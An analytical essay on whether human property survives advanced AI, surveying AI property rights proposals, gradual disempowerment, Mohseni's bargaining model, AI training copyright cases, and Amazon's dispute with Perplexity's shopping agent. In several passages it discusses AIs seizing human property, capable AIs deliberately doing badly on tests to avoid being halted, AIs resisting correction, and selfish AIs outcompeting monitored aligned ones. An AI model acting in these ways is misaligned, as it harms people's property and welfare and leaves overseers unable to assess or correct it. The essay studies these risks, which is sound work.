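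Filan then pointed out that people kill pigs even though pigs also want to live. Assadi answered that animals do not respect anyone else's right to live. But, as Filan noted, this changes the argument, because the original argument was that AIs would spare humans because they feared stronger AIs, not because humans reciprocate. Assadi also replied, more convincingly, that most people have never considered that a more capable successor might treat them as they treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming.

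### Property for AIs only

The simplest alternative rule would be that AIs may own property and humans may not. Assadi asks why AIs would draw the line between themselves and humans, when mixed groups of humans and AIs will share interests. He thinks denying AIs rights is the surest way to make that line matter, and points to slave revolts that targeted free people in general.

Filan suggested a more practical dividing line, between those who do useful work and those who do not, because AIs could then rob idle humans without threatening any AI that works. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete, so an AI that has saved money and expects a better model to replace it would not want a rule that lets others rob the idle.

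This is probably his strongest reply, but it works only if AIs care about what happens to them after they become obsolete. An AI that could pass its property to a successor with the same goals would have much less to fear from replacement. Gans's argument about self-regulating AI had a similar weakness, since it failed once AIs could give their successors the goals they wanted.

Filan also asked about AIs that never become obsolete. Suppose the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40%, and humans do none. Assadi said that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. If the weaker AIs earn 40 a year and demand 10% more to cover the new risk, the best AIs pay them an extra 4 a year. Those extra wages would cancel out the gain from a seizure worth 5 after 15 months, unless the fear fades sooner.

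But the best AIs might destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan noted that this makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for Americans, who could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck their own computers first, and that the economy might still need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs. Both thought it was unclear whether computers would remain so easy to destroy.

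Finally, Filan worried about a chain reaction. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is 39%, and with 500 it is 92%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would need to catch small thefts as well as large ones. A 0.2% chance of the system unravelling is enough to deter an AI that would gain 0.1 from a theft and lose 50 if the system unravelled, but a single small theft may pose less risk than that.

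Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

### Law in place of shared values

Assadi also cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2009 piece "Prefer Law to Values". The title would fit both arguments, since neither relies on AIs sharing human morals. People with very different beliefs live under the same property law, and Assadi argues that respect for property is not an innate human value. Hunter-gatherers commonly force a successful hunter to share his kill, and have sometimes murdered those who refused. Philosophers have made related proposals. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) calls for a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which humans and AIs cooperate for mutual benefit, instead of one-sided human control.

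Law cannot replace values altogether. Assadi concedes that property rights would not stop an AI that wanted to hurt people for its own sake. Somebody also has to write and enforce the law, and rich AIs might rather change it in their favour than break it.

Assadi believes that rights for AIs would also improve their values. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building one that chose to hand over some of its earnings. Filan objected that a company able to build such an AI could make it do anything the company wanted, so property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to align but that values will drift over many generations of models, and people will then need a system that protects their property. If alignment turns out to be hard, fewer companies would build AIs, and the proposal would work as a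 conditional pause.

### If AIs come to own nearly everything

AIs that earn wages, save and never retire would probably come to own more than humans. Assadi expects AIs to control most property almost regardless of what people do. Human owners would keep their property, but their share of the economy would become small, and they would probably have little influence over its rules.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion piece to Salib and Goldstein's article, answers that governments can tax large fortunes and redistribute the money, whether humans or AIs own them. AI companies could receive a share of what their AIs earn, so that the companies still had a reason to build them. The piece also argues that free AIs would work harder and innovate more than owned ones, as freed serfs did in Russia. Even if AIs consumed half of all resources, humans would be better off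 once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been otherwise.

That could take a long time. If rights for AIs raised growth from 5% to 8% a year and AIs consumed half of output, humans would have less than under the old system for about 25 years, until the economy was twice the size it would have been without those rights. If AIs consumed 90%, the economy would have to be ten times as large, which would take about 82 years. The gain in growth is also uncertain. Serfs worked harder when they could keep what they produced, but AIs may not.

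Redistribution could also weaken the reasons AIs are supposed to have for respecting property. Salib and Goldstein note that governments could tax AIs so heavily that their rights would be worthless. They think this unlikely, because governments rarely do it to foreign companies or to immigrants who can't vote, since they want to keep trading with them. But foreign companies own only part of an economy. If AIs owned nearly everything, taxes on them would have to fund most of what people without property live on. A moderate tax might leave AIs with enough to lose that they would still defend the system. A tax that took most of their income would leave them with less to lose, and they might see it as the start of the expropriation they feared.

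## The view that humans lose their property once they lose leverage

Proposals to let AIs own property are meant to give AIs something to lose if they rob people. A bleaker view focuses on leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party. On this view, governments and employers have respected people's property largely because they needed those people or feared them. AI that can do everything people do would remove both reasons. Courts might keep recognizing people's property titles for a time, but nobody with power would gain much by enforcing them.

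### Workers, then owners, then governments

Borretti's essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) addresses people who hope to secure their future by acquiring shares in AI companies before their jobs disappear. It assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. Borretti then tries to work out what would follow.

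Workers lose first, because companies replace them to raise profits. A few keep jobs where the law requires a human or customers want one, such as doctors who take the blame for an AI's mistakes. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result with a growth model. As computing power expands, labour's share of national income falls to zero, but wages do not, because they converge to the cost of the computing that could do the same work. In Borretti's account, the economy survives the loss of wages because the government taxes the AI companies, pays welfare and buys goods such as missiles.

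On this view, owners are the next to lose their property. Machines do all the work and the state enforces property rights, so neither production nor enforcement depends on the small group of shareholders. Aristocrats once had leverage because they supplied the army's officers, but machines can plan wars as well as fight them. When a war comes and the government wants the factories, the owners sue, and the government arrests them and takes their shares by changing an entry in a database. Generals and members of Congress then sit on the board of a weapons company, and the AI that runs it continues building missiles.

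The usual objection to this view is that countries that seize property ruin their own economies. Borretti replies that obedient machines, unlike the people in Olson's stationary bandit model, keep working when the state takes what they produce.

Obedient AI therefore makes this kind of expropriation easier, but much depends on whom it obeys. An AI loyal to particular shareholders might stop the production line when the police came for them. Borretti's AI obeys whoever the records name as owner, so anyone who can rewrite the records controls it. Julie Keegan's forged share transfer worked for the same reason. Engineers could build AI that accepts new owners only after an independent court approves, although a government at war might order them not to.

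Borretti says readers are most likely to disagree with the claim that the rich are politically weak, and this claim is the weakest step in the essay. States do not let companies own nuclear weapons, but rich people can fund campaigns and hold office themselves, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a small elite with a great deal at stake often gets the rules it wants. If the owners of the AI companies also ran the government, it would be unlikely to expropriate them, though it might expropriate everyone else. The argument is more convincing for an employee with a few shares than for a founder with political allies.

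Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* replies that the people who fear becoming an underclass still have considerable political power. The American government could tax or expropriate the leading AI laboratories, or ban some automation. This is a good reason to doubt that most people must end up poor, but it doesn't help Borretti's investor, whose shares would fund the redistribution.

On this view, governments are the last to lose their leverage. People need sleep and know only a fraction of what the AIs know, so a state that waits for its president to wake up loses to one that lets AI order the counter-attack. Competition between states then removes people from more and more decisions, until leaders only choose from a list that the AIs have prepared. This argument is persuasive about missile defence but less so about property law, because a country becomes no weaker militarily if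 its parliament spends six months debating a land tax. The danger is that whoever commands the automated army can ignore the parliament.

Borretti leaves open the possibility that people keep a productive niche through comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with the lawyer and her accountant. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit objects that economists generally approach such questions by letting a few quantities change while assuming that the structure of society stays the same.

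### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI planning to take it. These systems mostly produce what people want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that the systems depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

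In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because drinkers can pay for it, and most drinkers can pay because they do useful work. If AI does that work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

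Companies would hand work over to AI under competitive pressure. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to a firm that does not. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Governments also tax and regulate human employment much more heavily than AI. And people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves firms with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to use AI.

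Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs write, spread and consume ideas, an idea could flourish while the people it influenced suffered. This matters to owners because respect for property is partly a belief. If people came to think that idle owners deserve nothing, they could elect legislators who agreed, without having to defeat the courts.

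States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, but would need them less with advanced AI. Voters might still use the state to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from replacing people could spend part of the profit on changing policy and public opinion. Governments have seized property and murdered their subjects before, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, those governments still relied on people, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated state might survive without meeting those needs.

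Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that nobody in this story fights back and that every feedback loop in it makes the danger worse. Jedlička thinks societies would interpret what was happening to them, divide into camps and act, possibly well before AI was powerful enough to displace them. The expectation of AGI could cause a political upheaval before AGI exists, just as a bank can fail merely because its depositors expect it to.

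The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that every institution people might use to stop it is under the same pressure. But they do not estimate how strong the pressures are compared with the resistance, and that comparison decides the outcome. Resistance might not help owners either, because a movement against AI that came to power might start by taking the shares of people who had profited from AI.

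### Mohseni's bargaining model

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and AIs dividing one unit of resources, and asks how much leverage people would need for a peaceful bargain to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. Salib and Goldstein instead compared peace with war.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that humans get |
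| s | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) |
| κ | AI's output per unit of resources |
| θ | AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that remains without human help |
| γ | Cost of conflict to the AI, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| δ | Cost of conflict to humans, as a fraction of their well-being before AI |
| α | AI's alignment: the weight it gives to human well-being rather than its own goal |

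Human well-being can be modeled as 1 − e^(−s·x), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, s is 10, and a tenth of the resources gives people the same 0.63. In general, people need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI.

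Suppose a fully independent AI (θ = 1) that does not care about people (α = 0) could produce 1,000 with all the resources, or 900 if it left people a tenth. If people could destroy 150 of its output in a conflict, fighting would leave it with 850, so it would concede the tenth. If they could destroy only 50, fighting would leave it with 950, so it would refuse. The most it would then leave them is a twentieth, which gives them a well-being of 0.39, about 62% of what they had before AI. People therefore stay as well off as before only if they can destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce (γ > 1/s).

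An AI that still needs people would concede more. If a fraction 1 − θ of its productivity depends on human help and people could destroy a fraction γ of its output, it might accept any human share below 1 − θ + γ. For an AI that is 95% independent, with 8% of its output at risk, the limit is 13%, so a human share of a tenth is still possible. This assumes that a tenth is also enough to sustain the human labour and infrastructure the AI depends on.

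The limit is the most the AI would agree to give people, and they may get much less. Suppose a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and a conflict would halve their former well-being. An AI that bargains hard enough would give them only the twentieth, even if it could produce nothing without them. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. For people, that can be far less than they had before they met the AI, because they could lose so much in a conflict.

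Growth in AI capability affects people's leverage in two opposite ways. If the damage people could do stayed at 150 while the AI's potential output rose from 1,000 to 10,000, γ would fall from 15% to 1.5%. But AI may also make resources more productive for people, so that they need a smaller share. If D is the damage people can do and κ is the AI's potential output, the condition γ > 1/s becomes s·D > κ. With s at 10 and D at 150, people can keep a tenth of the resources until the AI's potential output passes 1,500. If s rose to 100, they would need only a hundredth, and could keep it until the AI's potential output passed 15,000.

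Being as well off as before is a much weaker standard than keeping one's property. In this example, people who keep a tenth of the world's resources are as well off as before, even though they have lost nine-tenths of what they held. A fully independent, uncaring AI would leave people everything only if fighting them made it lose all of its output. The model's good outcomes can therefore include the expropriation of most human property.

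Mohseni also answers the argument from comparative advantage. Comparative advantage implies that people would add something to production, but to keep their leverage, what they add has to be worth more than the share they need, and they have to be hard to replace with one another. If an AI can buy the same help from any of several similar groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets no more than its disagreement payoff. Only a supplier that nobody can undercut, such as a group that jointly controls the chip supply, keeps its leverage.

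In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays as well off as before, even if the AI is uncaring, until the AI is more than 92% independent. For everyone else to stay as well off when the AI is only half independent, its alignment must be 0.81. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from assuming that the group also bargains better and would lose less in a conflict. Controlling something the AI needs, such as chips, is different from owning shares in the company that makes them. A shareholder's say over a chip factory depends on a share register and a court, so it cannot be what makes the register and the court reliable.

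### How much an AI would have to care

Mohseni shows that once people have no leverage left, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. The AI gives human well-being a weight of α and output a weight of 1 − α. Giving people slightly more of the resources lowers output at a rate of κ and, at the share people need, raises their well-being at a rate of s/e, where e is about 2.72. An AI with all the bargaining power therefore leaves them enough only if α is above κ/(κ + s/e).

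| AI's output per unit (κ) | Required alignment if s stays at 10 | Required alignment if s grows with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

The numbers depend on the units used to measure output and well-being, so 0.73 has no meaning outside the example. The important difference is that only the middle column approaches 1, which represents perfect alignment. That column describes what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, where another unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI, relative to its value to people, as the AI becomes more capable. When Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, many required near-perfect alignment if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but none did if that value stayed fixed.

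People who foresaw a bad bargain might stop AI development while they still could, even if continuing could have made both sides richer. A credible promise from the AI would solve this, but the AI, like the kings of England, would have trouble committing to one. Moderate alignment can make the problem worse. In a numerical example, people wastefully halted development in 65% of the situations tested when the AI did not care about them, and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8. The more caring AI gave them a better deal at the start, so they had more to protect by stopping. When alignment was 0.998 or higher, they never halted development wastefully.

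People would also need to know when to stop. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. The tests then fail to identify the systems people most want to know about.

Alignment also has to last as developers and AIs make new versions. Suppose an aligned AI leaves 10% of its resources to people, a misaligned one keeps everything, and each kind multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, which is more than the 10% they keep by not sharing, so they die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the expected penalty is 7.5% and the misaligned AIs spread.

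If the monitors are AIs from the same population, their quality falls as misaligned AIs become more common. In this example, with a detection rate that starts at 30%, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than one-third of the population and take over if they make up more.

The assumption that AIs which keep more resources also multiply faster is questionable today, because developers choose which models to copy and retire the ones that customers dislike. Mohseni counts both as penalties. An AI that kept its own earnings and paid for its own copies would fit the assumption much better. Salib and Goldstein want to restrict copying for this sort of reason, but letting AIs own property would still make the world more like the one in which Mohseni's selfish AIs win.

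Mohseni's proofs assume that more capable AI needs people less, bargains better, loses proportionally less in a conflict and can do people more harm. The claim about near-perfect alignment also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. Some of these assumptions could turn out to be false. For example, new kinds of work might keep appearing in which people are still useful, and AI would then not become independent enough of people for them to lose out.

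### Losing property without a seizure

People can lose their property through sales, taxes and contracts that a court would uphold, without any military force or hacking.

Rising prices are the simplest way people could lose the benefit of their property. Kulveit and colleagues think AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in a booming economy. Suppose a pensioner's income grows by 10% a year while the price of food and housing grows by 15%. After twenty years, the income buys about 41% as much food and housing as it did at the start, even though nobody has broken a law or touched the pension fund. As the human share of spending shrinks, companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains for some goods that only people use.

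Landowners gain from the same bidding, which complicates Trammell and Patel's prediction that families whose main asset is a house would fall behind because houses are of no use to robots. If AIs want the land under a house, its owner could become rich by selling, and the people in danger would be tenants and people on fixed incomes. A broad portfolio of shares would also protect people if it grew as fast as the price of what they needed.

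Taxes could take this protection away. Suppose a retired couple own a house on land worth $200,000 and pay a 2% land tax, or $4,000 a year, out of an investment income of $10,000. If the land price rises by 20% a year and their income by 10%, the tax exceeds their whole income in the eleventh year. They can sell the land for about $1.5 million, but they can't afford to stay, and if land prices are rising everywhere they will have trouble finding a cheaper place. A legislature that answered to AIs, or to the people who owned them, could produce the same result sooner by raising the rate. Even though the tax would be the same for everybody, it would force out the couple and not an AI company that could easily pay it by filling the plot with servers.

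Assadi's argument that property works as a focal point is weaker against this kind of loss. Seizing a house might frighten every AI that owns anything, but a heavy tax on land that yields little would frighten only the owners of such land, which would not include productive AIs. Productive AIs might still oppose the tax if they expected to become obsolete, or if they feared that a rival group would design the next tax to fall on them. Young workers today could likewise gain from voting to tax away the savings of the old. They hold back partly because they love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and an AI might have neither reason.

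Bad bargains are even harder to prevent, because the owner agrees to them. If people lose 2% of their wealth a year by dealing with partners who understand the contracts far better than they do, they will have 36% left after fifty years. They could hire their own AI advisers, but they would have to trust advice they couldn't check.

A land tax designed to drive people out is probably expropriation. Losing a tenancy to a higher bidder is not, because the tenant never had a claim to stay at the old rent, and neither is a ruinous bargain that the owner freely agreed to. These losses call for different protections. Honest courts are a good defence against seizure, but they would enforce the higher rent and the bad contract. People also need assets whose value keeps up with rising prices, and a say in who sets taxes to guard against hostile ones.

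### Why AIs might leave people alone

The best reply to this view is that an AI that does not need people may not want anything from them either. Barnett argues this in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), a post in favour of legal rights for AIs, and in the discussion below it. As people matter less to the economy, it becomes easier for AIs to harm them but also "less important to do so". Similarly, hunter-gatherers seldom get in anyone's way today, but other people might have a reason to fight them if they controlled the major governments.

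This is a good argument against one motive for harm, the wish to remove a rival. It does not apply to an AI that simply wants the land. Barnett considers a version of this objection, that people clear forests without caring about the animals in them, but doubts that AIs would treat people the same way. Barnett expects AIs to add so much to the economy that people could at least secure a comfortable retirement.

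A critic in the same discussion argued that AIs that did not care about people would all gain by agreeing to take everything people own, and that any settlement the AIs offered would get worse as people became weaker. Barnett answered that people with very different aims cooperate because institutions make crime a poor strategy. The critic replied that these institutions depend on officials who mostly want to follow the rules. Keeping most judges and police officers honest is fairly easy when only about one person in a hundred is indifferent to the rules, but much harder when nearly everyone is.

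The dispute is partly about what AIs could gain by robbing people and what they would lose by doing so. Barnett expects both to fall together. In Mohseni's model, an independent, uncaring AI leaves people a share only if that share is smaller than the fraction of output they could destroy. If people hold 1% of all resources and could destroy 2% of the AI's output, they keep what they have. If they could destroy only 0.5%, they lose it, however unimportant they have become. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have would leave them no worse off than before it existed, even though it would not need them and might not care about them.

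How much an AI would give up by leaving humans a small share depends on what the AI wants. Suppose people need one unit of resources out of 1,000. If an AI values every unit equally, already having 999 gives it no reason to leave the last one. If instead it values every doubling of its resources equally, the last unit is worth only about 1/700 of a doubling, and even a slight concern for people or a slight fear of trouble would be enough for it to leave that unit alone. Keeping horses and mules in the United States cost little compared with the size of the whole economy, but their numbers still fell by more than half once farmers had tractors, because each owner compared the cost of a horse with what the horse did for him.

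People would also be dealing with many AIs. In Mohseni's model, if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, a single AI with too little concern for people eventually reduces the human share to the minimum people need to be as well off as before, or below it, because the generous AIs give away resources and shrink relative to the selfish one. Other AIs could stop this by enforcing the law against the selfish AI, but human property would then be as safe as the enforcers wanted it to be.

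Barnett would accept a comfortable retirement as a good outcome. People who also want to be able to correct the AI would need it to concede more, because every correction makes it give up part of its goal. In another of Mohseni's results, if people give equal weight to control and consumption and full control would let them correct the AI 10% of the time, the AI's alignment has to be at least 0.17. The minimum rises to 0.5 if full control would let them correct it half of the time. An AI therefore has to care more about people to accept more effective oversight, even if its goals are modest and everyone has enough to live on.

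## The view that legislatures and courts will redraw property rights

Property law changes all the time without a revolution. Legislatures create new rights, as they did with patents, and courts decide who holds a right that nobody had needed to define before. People who expect this to continue under advanced AI think that voters and judges will keep adjusting who may use an asset and who receives its income, so owners' rights will change but not disappear.

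In June 2026 Séb Krier, a researcher on AI policy, objected that people who predict a permanent underclass treat institutions as servants of capital owners. The objection is strongest against forecasts that a few families will own nearly everything, because these assume that legislatures and courts would enforce the families' claims for centuries without changing them. It is weaker against Borretti's essay on the permanent underclass, in which the state turns on the owners. It also does not settle whether institutions would still answer to the public once they no longer needed its work. But courts and legislatures have already begun to decide who owns what in an economy with AI, and large companies have not always got what they wanted.

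### The right to train on a book

AI companies train their models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it copied from the web without permission. Until recently, a single forum answer or holiday photograph was worth almost nothing as training data, so people had little reason to settle who could sell the right to train on it. They began to fight over that right once it became valuable, as Demsetz's theory of property would predict. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, compare online content with the city streets that self-driving cars need. AI has made both into valuable inputs, but their ownership is often unclear, and Beraja and Yuchtman expect litigation and regulation to clarify it.

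American copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, with an exception for "fair use". Judges decide what is fair by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025 two federal judges in the same California district applied this test to similar facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that Anthropic could train its Claude models on books it had bought, but did not extend this to books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge sided with Meta even though its books came from pirate sites, but stressed that the authors might have won with better evidence. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) concludes that neither authors nor AI companies can tell in advance what the law allows.

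Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over pirated books. The settlement covered past copying but set no legal precedent for other companies.

Whether AI companies expropriated writers by training on their work depends on what the writers owned to begin with. If copyright always covered training, the companies took something from millions of people without paying, but if it never did, the writers missed a source of income and lost no property. A court that decides this for the first time is in effect assigning the right, and either decision makes somebody poorer. Owners of other assets can expect similar cases, because AI may create a market for things that no deed or licence mentions, such as a recorded voice or the readings from a factory's sensors.

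### Why a strict right might earn authors little

A common argument for strict rights is that if authors clearly own the right to train on their work, they and the AI companies will agree on a price. Farboodi and colleagues built a model to compare strict rights with free use. Each creator chooses how good to make a piece of content, and better content costs more to produce. One AI company combines all the content to answer its users' questions. If use is free, creators earn nothing from the company and, in the model, produce nothing. Under strict rights they are paid, but not much, partly because their works resemble one another. For example, a company that buys one introduction to statistics gets much of what is in every other introduction.

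Suppose 100 creators make equally good works, and the errors in any two works have the same correlation, ρ. Together the works are worth as much as 100/(1 + 99ρ) independent works. Suppose also that the company can refuse any one creator and still buy from the other 99, so it pays each creator only what it would lose by leaving that creator out.

| Correlation between works | Independent works the 100 are worth | Creators' share of the total value |
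|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the creators own everything the company needs but collect a hundredth of its value. They could ask for much more if they bargained together, because the company could not operate if they all withheld what they own.

Farboodi and colleagues assume that the company sets one price per unit of quality, and find that the combined quality is exactly half of what would be best for society. The company's power as the only buyer is enough to cause this. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 10 to the company, and a creator's first unit costs about 1 to make, the second about 2 and so on. Society does best if each creator makes 10 units. But a company that offers a price p gets p units from each creator and earns (10 − p)·p, which is largest when p is 5, so each creator makes 5. Quality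 is half of the ideal even if the works have nothing in common. If the works are similar, each unit is worth less than 10 to the company, so it offers a lower price and creators make less. More competition between AI companies might therefore help authors as much as stronger copyright.

In the model, these low prices do the most harm to original work. Conventional creators put in nearly as much effort as would be best for society, because more effort from them would add little that others have not already supplied. The most original creators put in only about half the effort that would be best. Farboodi and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet proved, that AI models would eventually deteriorate as a result. For example, if an AI model's quality falls by 10% a year and only new human work restores it, halving that work from 5 units a year to 2.5 would halve the quality it can sustain, from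 50 to 25.

The model leaves out people who write for readers, students or an employer and would keep writing even if AI companies paid them nothing, so the prediction that free use would end human content altogether is too strong. Farboodi and colleagues plan to add direct sales in later work.

They propose an intermediary like the societies that license music for composers. It would bargain for all creators, charge AI companies a large fixed fee and a small fee per use, and spend part of the money on a bonus for original work. This would redraw the right again, since authors would get a share of a common fund instead of a veto over the use of their own books. The intermediary would also have its own politics, and some creators would lose. If every member had one vote, the majority, who make conventional work, could abolish the bonus and keep the money.

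### Whether a shop may turn away a customer's agent

An Amazon customer may log in and buy a kettle, but it is less clear whether she may have a program do this for her. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that does so. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

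Amazon sued, and on 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by continuing to access those systems after Amazon told it to stop.

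On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw this order out. The act applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges held that it is the user who accesses Amazon, since the user's own browser requests the page, and that receiving screenshots and returning instructions is not entering Amazon's servers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

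This is some evidence for Krier's side. Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, asked a court to protect its control over its own shop and lost. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* lists the institute and two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union among those who had asked the judges to reject Amazon's reading. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

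But the judges limited their decision to the meaning of one word in the hacking laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its site through its terms of service, which it soon did. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, with a message that unauthorized agents violate conditions its customers have agreed to. The next day Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity based on contract law. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

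Amazon's customers are therefore not much better off than before the ruling. Amazon has lost one legal option but still runs the servers, so in Barzel's terms it keeps most of the economic right to decide who shops there. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. He worries that people would have to check every website's terms before sending an agent to it, but he also sees why the law might back a site owner who has plainly said no.

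### Who should hold the veto

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat this dispute as being about a gap in property law. A user's account lets her do certain things, but nobody has settled whether she must do them herself. They define a delegation right as the right to have an automated proxy use an existing account on one's behalf. The user can withdraw the permission at any time, the account stays in her name, and the proxy may do only what she could do herself.

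In their model, a user, an agent company and a platform each invest before bargaining over the gains. The user sets up instructions, the agent company adapts its software to the site, and the platform maintains its systems. The three parties divide the gains by the Shapley value, a formula that gives each party the average amount it adds to the total across all the orders in which the parties could join.

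Suppose the user, agent company and platform create 12 units of value together, the user and platform create 4 without the agent company, and the agent company and platform create 2 without the user. If the platform has a veto, the user and agent company can create nothing without it, and the formula gives the user 4, the agent company 3 and the platform 5. If the user has a delegation right, the user and agent company can create 3 without the platform, and the formula gives the user 4.5, the agent company 3.5 and the platform 4. The total is 12 in both cases, but the veto moves 1 unit to the platform. Users and agent companies who foresee this have less reason to invest, which economists call a hold-up problem.

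Full user control also has a drawback, because an agent can overload a site or expose other people's information, while the company that makes the agent bears only part of the harm. The danger is greater in a messaging app than in a shop, because messages belong partly to the people who sent them. Zhang and Xu therefore suggest a third regime, in which platforms must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

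| Who decides | Agent company's investment | Total welfare | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal outcome | 1.89 | 10.90 | None |
| Platform | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| User, if the agent has a certificate | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu present these figures as illustrations, not estimates. The output figures they print beside them do not match their formula, but recalculating welfare from the investments they report gives the same ranking. Their firmest result is that the veto discourages investment, which held in all 14 variants of the model they tried. The effect is small here: a delegation right raises the agent company's investment by only 7%.

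The case for certification is weaker than it appears in the table. The model uses one variable for everything the agent company invests, so a company that spends more to meet the safety standard also builds a more useful agent. A real company might spend the money on audit logs, which do not help users find lower prices. The best standard in the model also requires more spending than the company would choose, so a government might have to subsidize it. The outcome would also depend heavily on who wrote the standard, because a platform that could set the requirements could use them to regain its veto.

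If AI agents come to handle most of people's shopping and investing, a bank or broker that can block them could charge for access. Its customers would still own their money and shares but would benefit less from them.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

The Ninth Circuit treated an agent as a tool under existing law, but some legislators want statutes that remove any doubt. In September 2026 Kentucky was considering a bill to declare that AI cannot be a legal person, as three states already have. The bill, from the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel, would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

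Laws that deny AI legal personhood change little now, because AI agents already cannot own anything. They matter more for the future, because they stop judges from extending personhood to AI case by case. But a legislature can repeal such a law by an ordinary vote, so it offers little protection if AIs, or people who profit from them, gain a great deal of influence over legislators. Some people also think AIs would be safer if they had property to lose, and these laws rule out that possible safeguard.

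An AI can control property without being a legal person if a company holds the property. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Every act of the corporation would need a digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could share it in limited form with other AIs. Managers would have to choose these helpers carefully, because one with different goals might spend the company's money and computing power on its own projects. Arbel and colleagues expect that such companies would also try to avoid harming others, because paying damages would leave them with fewer resources for their goals.

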